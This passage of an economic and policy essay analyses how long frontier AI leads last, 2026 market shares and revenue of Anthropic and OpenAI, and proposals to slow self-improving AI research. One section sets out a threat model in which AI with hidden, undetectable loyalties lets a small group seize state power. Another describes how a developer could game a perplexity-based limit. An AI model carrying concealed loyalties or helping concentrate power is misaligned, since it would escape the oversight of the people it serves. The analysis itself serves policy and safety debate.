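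The followers must therefore also have sped up, whether by using their own agents or by copying. That is the strongest evidence so far that a frontier lead is limited, but it covers only publicly available models. If leaders are holding back their best models for longer than they used to, the true lag may already be growing without anyone outside the companies being able to tell.

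## What a lasting lead would mean for power among AI developers

Followers have so far stayed about three months behind the best public AI models. Whether that lead matters depends on what the leader wants to do with it. Three months is too short to raise prices much, because customers can put up with a slightly worse model until the next one arrives, but it could be plenty of time to break into another country's military networks.

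### Different kinds of power need different leads

| Kind of power | What the leader needs | How long the lead must last |
|---|---|---|
| Charging high prices | A model so much better that customers won't accept the next best | Years, since high profits attract rivals |
| Controlling a technology others depend on | Customers with no adequate substitute | Longer than customers need to move to another supplier |
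| Political or military power | Abilities that a government can't match or defend against | Possibly weeks |

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice that it would stop supplying models. Cursor could survive the loss because it could turn to other suppliers and to its own model. If no other developer sold a comparable model, a bank that had built its systems around one developer's model would have to accept whatever terms that developer set.

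A short, bounded lead that would raise little antitrust concern could still be dangerous militarily, because it can do permanent damage. If one side disables the other's networks or weapons, having an equally good model three months later doesn't help the victim.

### The case for a market with few developers

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) makes the basic economic argument that training a leading model costs far more than serving an additional customer. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on a model and $2 to serve every million tokens. If one sells 5 billion million-token units and the other sells 1 billion, their total costs are $4 and $12 per unit. The larger company can charge $11 and make a large profit at a price its rival can't match without losing money.

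Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected strong competition among less capable models. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), they described fierce competition among the leaders too, but still thought economies of scale could later tip the market toward monopoly. They also worried that a company owning the chips or cloud services could favor its own models.

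Scarce computing power strengthens the argument. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in one quarter, mainly because it had to rent chips at short notice. Its share prospectus says such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the cost of the short-term capacity at $5 billion. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Few companies could persuade suppliers to accept a commitment that large.

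Revenue can then pay for more experiments, which improve the next model and bring in more revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as putting this loop at the core of the business plan. Anthropic wants to use its AI to improve its AI, and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

### Market shares and revenue in 2026

The figures that best fit this theory come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, which estimates how businesses divide their spending on direct access to AI models.

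| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 5% |

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. For the three named companies, the total rose from 2,770 to 4,067 in a year. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when the total is above 1,800. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so it has a reason to publish figures that favor Anthropic, although other data also puts Anthropic first.

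The same table fits poorly with the idea that money and users decide the winner. Google has its own chips, enormous profits and billions of users, but it lost more than half its share in a year.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power. A company may win share because it is better, and measured concentration depends on how one defines the market. The definition matters here because Menlo Ventures' shares leave out consumers, who supply about half of OpenAI's revenue. The shares also measure spending rather than usage, and openly available models received only 4% of the spending but handled 19% of the usage. If both figures describe the same market, businesses pay more than five times as much per unit of usage for proprietary models.

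That premium suggests the leaders have some power over prices. But part of it may reflect harder tasks. Some companies also run open models on their own machines, and those costs may not count as spending on AI models.

Revenue has been less stable. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% in three months, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

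| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion | OpenAI, by 2.7 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | Anthropic, by 1.7 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | Anthropic, by 1.7 times |

OpenAI led in 2025 but fell behind Anthropic within a year. Anthropic's revenue lead then grew from about $5 billion to $7 billion, but its relative lead didn't change because both companies grew at the same rate. Their figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own portion in some of these channels (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*).

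OpenAI also outspent Anthropic on less revenue. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI's expenses came to about $20.9 billion, against Anthropic's $17.5 billion. Investors covered OpenAI's loss. As long as they keep doing so, a lead in revenue doesn't turn into a lead in experiments, so their willingness to fund losses is one of the main things keeping the market competitive. They could become less willing after news like OpenAI's in October, when it gave a figure for annualized revenue $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's theory, dominance begins when the weaker company stops investing.

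### Customers who use both

A company with market power doesn't have to worry much about customers leaving. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian 2026) tracks spending by American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card and payments company. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI. So at least 28.6% paid both, or at least half of the businesses that buy AI. These companies can move work from one supplier to the other without signing a new contract.

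Anthropic first overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers in May, but OpenAI began growing faster in the summer, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site. Сизов warns that Ramp's customers lean toward technology companies and leave out many large corporations.

A third supplier, SpaceX's AI business, is also gaining ground, rising 2.2 percentage points in a month to 6.3% of Ramp's customers. Prices are falling too, with the average price of a million tokens down 21% in October alone. Some of that drop could come from people choosing cheaper models, but the most expensive models' share of spending rose slightly over the same month. Anthropic reported in a filing that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

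In Kharazian's data, about 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Most of them are technology, finance and technical services companies with venture capital behind them. This is a risk for the leaders, because the ranking could change if a few thousand buyers switched developers.

Two companies share most of the market for business customers, but either could lose its position, so this doesn't look like lasting dominance.

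### Could one developer outgrow everyone else?

Korinek and Vipra's argument leads to a few rich companies. Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research nonprofit, worry about something worse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in 2025, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Together with Davidson's work on self-improving software, the argument goes roughly like this:

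1. A developer's AI becomes able to do all the company's AI research.
2. Research then speeds up, so the developer that gets there first pulls far ahead.
3. It has the equivalent of a huge expert workforce, which it can put to work on hacking, weapons, strategy or persuasion.
4. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse. An AI workforce that obeys one person removes that obstacle.

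The group might be a company's executives or a head of state. Davidson and his co-authors are especially concerned about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with loyalties that nobody else can detect, and leaders who keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves.

The first step, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, may be close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially.

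The second step depends on how fast AI improves. We can measure each developer by how much AI work it can do with a fixed number of chips, and assume that a follower stays exactly 93 days behind.

| Time the leader takes to double its AI work | Leader's AI work for each unit of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 2.0 |
| 1 month | 8.3 |
| 2 weeks | 100 |

The ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time does, and keeps growing if each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson has similarly argued that one country could outgrow the rest of the world if economic growth keeps accelerating.

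But progress would have to accelerate a lot. In the previous section's example, the first doubling took six months and *r* measured how strongly better software feeds back into research. If *r* is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, it takes nearly four years for doublings to get shorter than a month, and software would by then be about 65,000 times as efficient. Efficiency might well reach a physical limit before that. If *r* is 2, doublings get that short after about 18 months and a 64-fold improvement. A shortage of chips would slow both cases. If the first doubling took two months instead of six, each case would take a third as long.

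A runaway lead is therefore possible under some published estimates, but mid-range estimates don't predict one in the first year or two.

The third step is harder to test. Computer attacks and propaganda need only software, so a company could quickly turn a lead in AI into the ability to carry them out. Building weapons and factories takes materials, machines and time, and governments control much of the land, electricity and trade that this work depends on.

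### What could stop it

Well-funded rivals are the most obvious check on a leading developer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX are all trying to automate research too, and no public evidence shows that any of them is far ahead. Followers also copy quickly, but copying is a weaker check if the leader keeps its best model private, as the previous section explained.

Customers can restrain only a developer that needs their money, so they are a weaker check than their behavior in the market suggests. A company that stopped selling its best model to use it privately would lose revenue. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its operating expenses were $17.5 billion a quarter. It could cover those expenses for about two years without selling anything, if its lenders and suppliers cooperated.

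Governments have more power over AI developers than customers do, because a data center can't be hidden or moved abroad and needs permits and electricity. Regulators can also affect which developer wins. Kharazian, quoted by Сизов, attributed slow adoption of Anthropic's Fable 5 partly to its price and partly to rules on keeping customers' data.

A government can only intervene in time, though, if it knows what is happening inside the company, and the relevant models may not be public. Independent evaluators are therefore important for more than safety testing. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says a White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry.

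Government control wouldn't fully address Davidson's worry, because a head of state might also misuse the technology. A state that took over the leading developer would end the company's power but might greatly increase its own.

Power can also be concentrated inside a company, and more competition between developers would not change who controls each one. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual arrangement in which a company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the board and is meant to protect Anthropic's public mission. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule that trust.

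### Making developers wait before using their own models

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow down. The November essay added a rule for the research loop. A developer that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of the rule as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

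Research continues during the wait because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research *g* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets research back by *W* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

| Speed-up from each new model | Lost to a 14-day wait | Lost to a 60-day wait | Lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
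| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The rule therefore does little while the loop is weak and more as it gets stronger. In the lead equation it reduces *f*.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to the pressure on AI developers to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Rivals gain ground on a developer that waits alone. If each new model made research 1.2 times as fast, a developer that waited 60 days when nobody else did would lose 10 days per model, and nine models would use up a three-month lead. If each model made research twice as fast, about three would use it up.

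Amodei also delayed a training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the meantime, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these and other measures would gain. The table combines figures from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

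| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work |
| A 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 15% limit on the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

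The training delay gains so little time because the research behind the model continues, so the company can train a better model when it starts. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock get similar results for the waits: 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day one, measured by when superintelligence arrives. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because they use the AI Futures Project's own model.

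Critics find Anthropic's step far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that a self-improving AI might need six more generations to become dangerous. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one. Lifland wants a pause in AI research followed by a deal with China, because getting the risk very low would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. A country that slows down alone loses its lead if the delay lasts longer than the lead. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

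### Would such rules protect the leaders?

Amodei admits that calling for regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha rejects the charge because Amodei's concern seems genuine. But a sincere person can still propose a rule that helps their company, so asking how each rule would affect rivals is more useful.

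Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators have fixed costs. If complying cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its current annualized revenue, while a start-up with $500 million in sales would pay 10%. A law could avoid this disparity by covering only the largest developers.

Letting officials block a model gives an advantage to companies with good lawyers and friends in government. Lifland accepts that disputed judgment calls are unavoidable, but prefers them to letting companies judge their own risks.

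A legally required waiting period for new models could hurt the leader more than anyone. If the law applied only to models stronger than any already in use, a follower that reached the same level three months later wouldn't have to wait, and the leader would lose some of its head start with every model. If the law compared each model with its developer's previous one, every developer would wait and the ranking would stay the same.

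Under Larsen and Dean's 15% limit, a developer with ten times as many chips as another would still have ten times as many for research. In their example of how a company might divide its computing power today, 64% goes to making models more capable. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting that share to 15% would make software progress about half as fast with the same labor, and slower still if the AI agents doing the research also run on that 15%.

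OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a common ceiling for AI developers based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers who were behind could catch up to the ceiling, but nobody could pass it until monitoring improved. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) object in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could cheat, for example by training a model never to use the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text but no less capable.

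The rest of Amodei's plan is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. A company seeking protection would want federal law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as opposing both, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz is more critical of Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front so that others will copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent even for a company that is behind, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

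### Giving rivals more computing power

Remedies for market power usually aim to help rivals catch up, as Mehta's order that Google share search data does. For AI developers, chips are probably scarcer than data, so governments could pay for computing power that smaller developers can use, or stop cloud companies from favoring their own models.

Giving one challenger a tenth as much computing as Anthropic would cost about $4 billion a year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending. By Greenblatt's formula, a developer working on its own with a tenth of the leader's research chips and the same labor would progress about 35% as fast as the leader, and doubling its chips would raise that to 48%. In practice, followers do much better than this because they copy leaders, so subsidized chips would help most if leaders became better at keeping secrets.

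Wider access also makes a slowdown harder. Three companies can agree to a 60-day pause more easily than thirty can, and a regulator has fewer data centers to inspect when there are fewer companies. Davidson and his co-authors make a narrower proposal to give several independent parties access to the strongest systems and check those systems for hidden loyalties. That addresses misuse of power without adding more developers to the race.

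Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, with inspections because neither side trusts the other. No developer could then use its models to pull far ahead of the others. The two governments would decide what counts as dangerous, so they would hold much of the power that people fear a company might gain.
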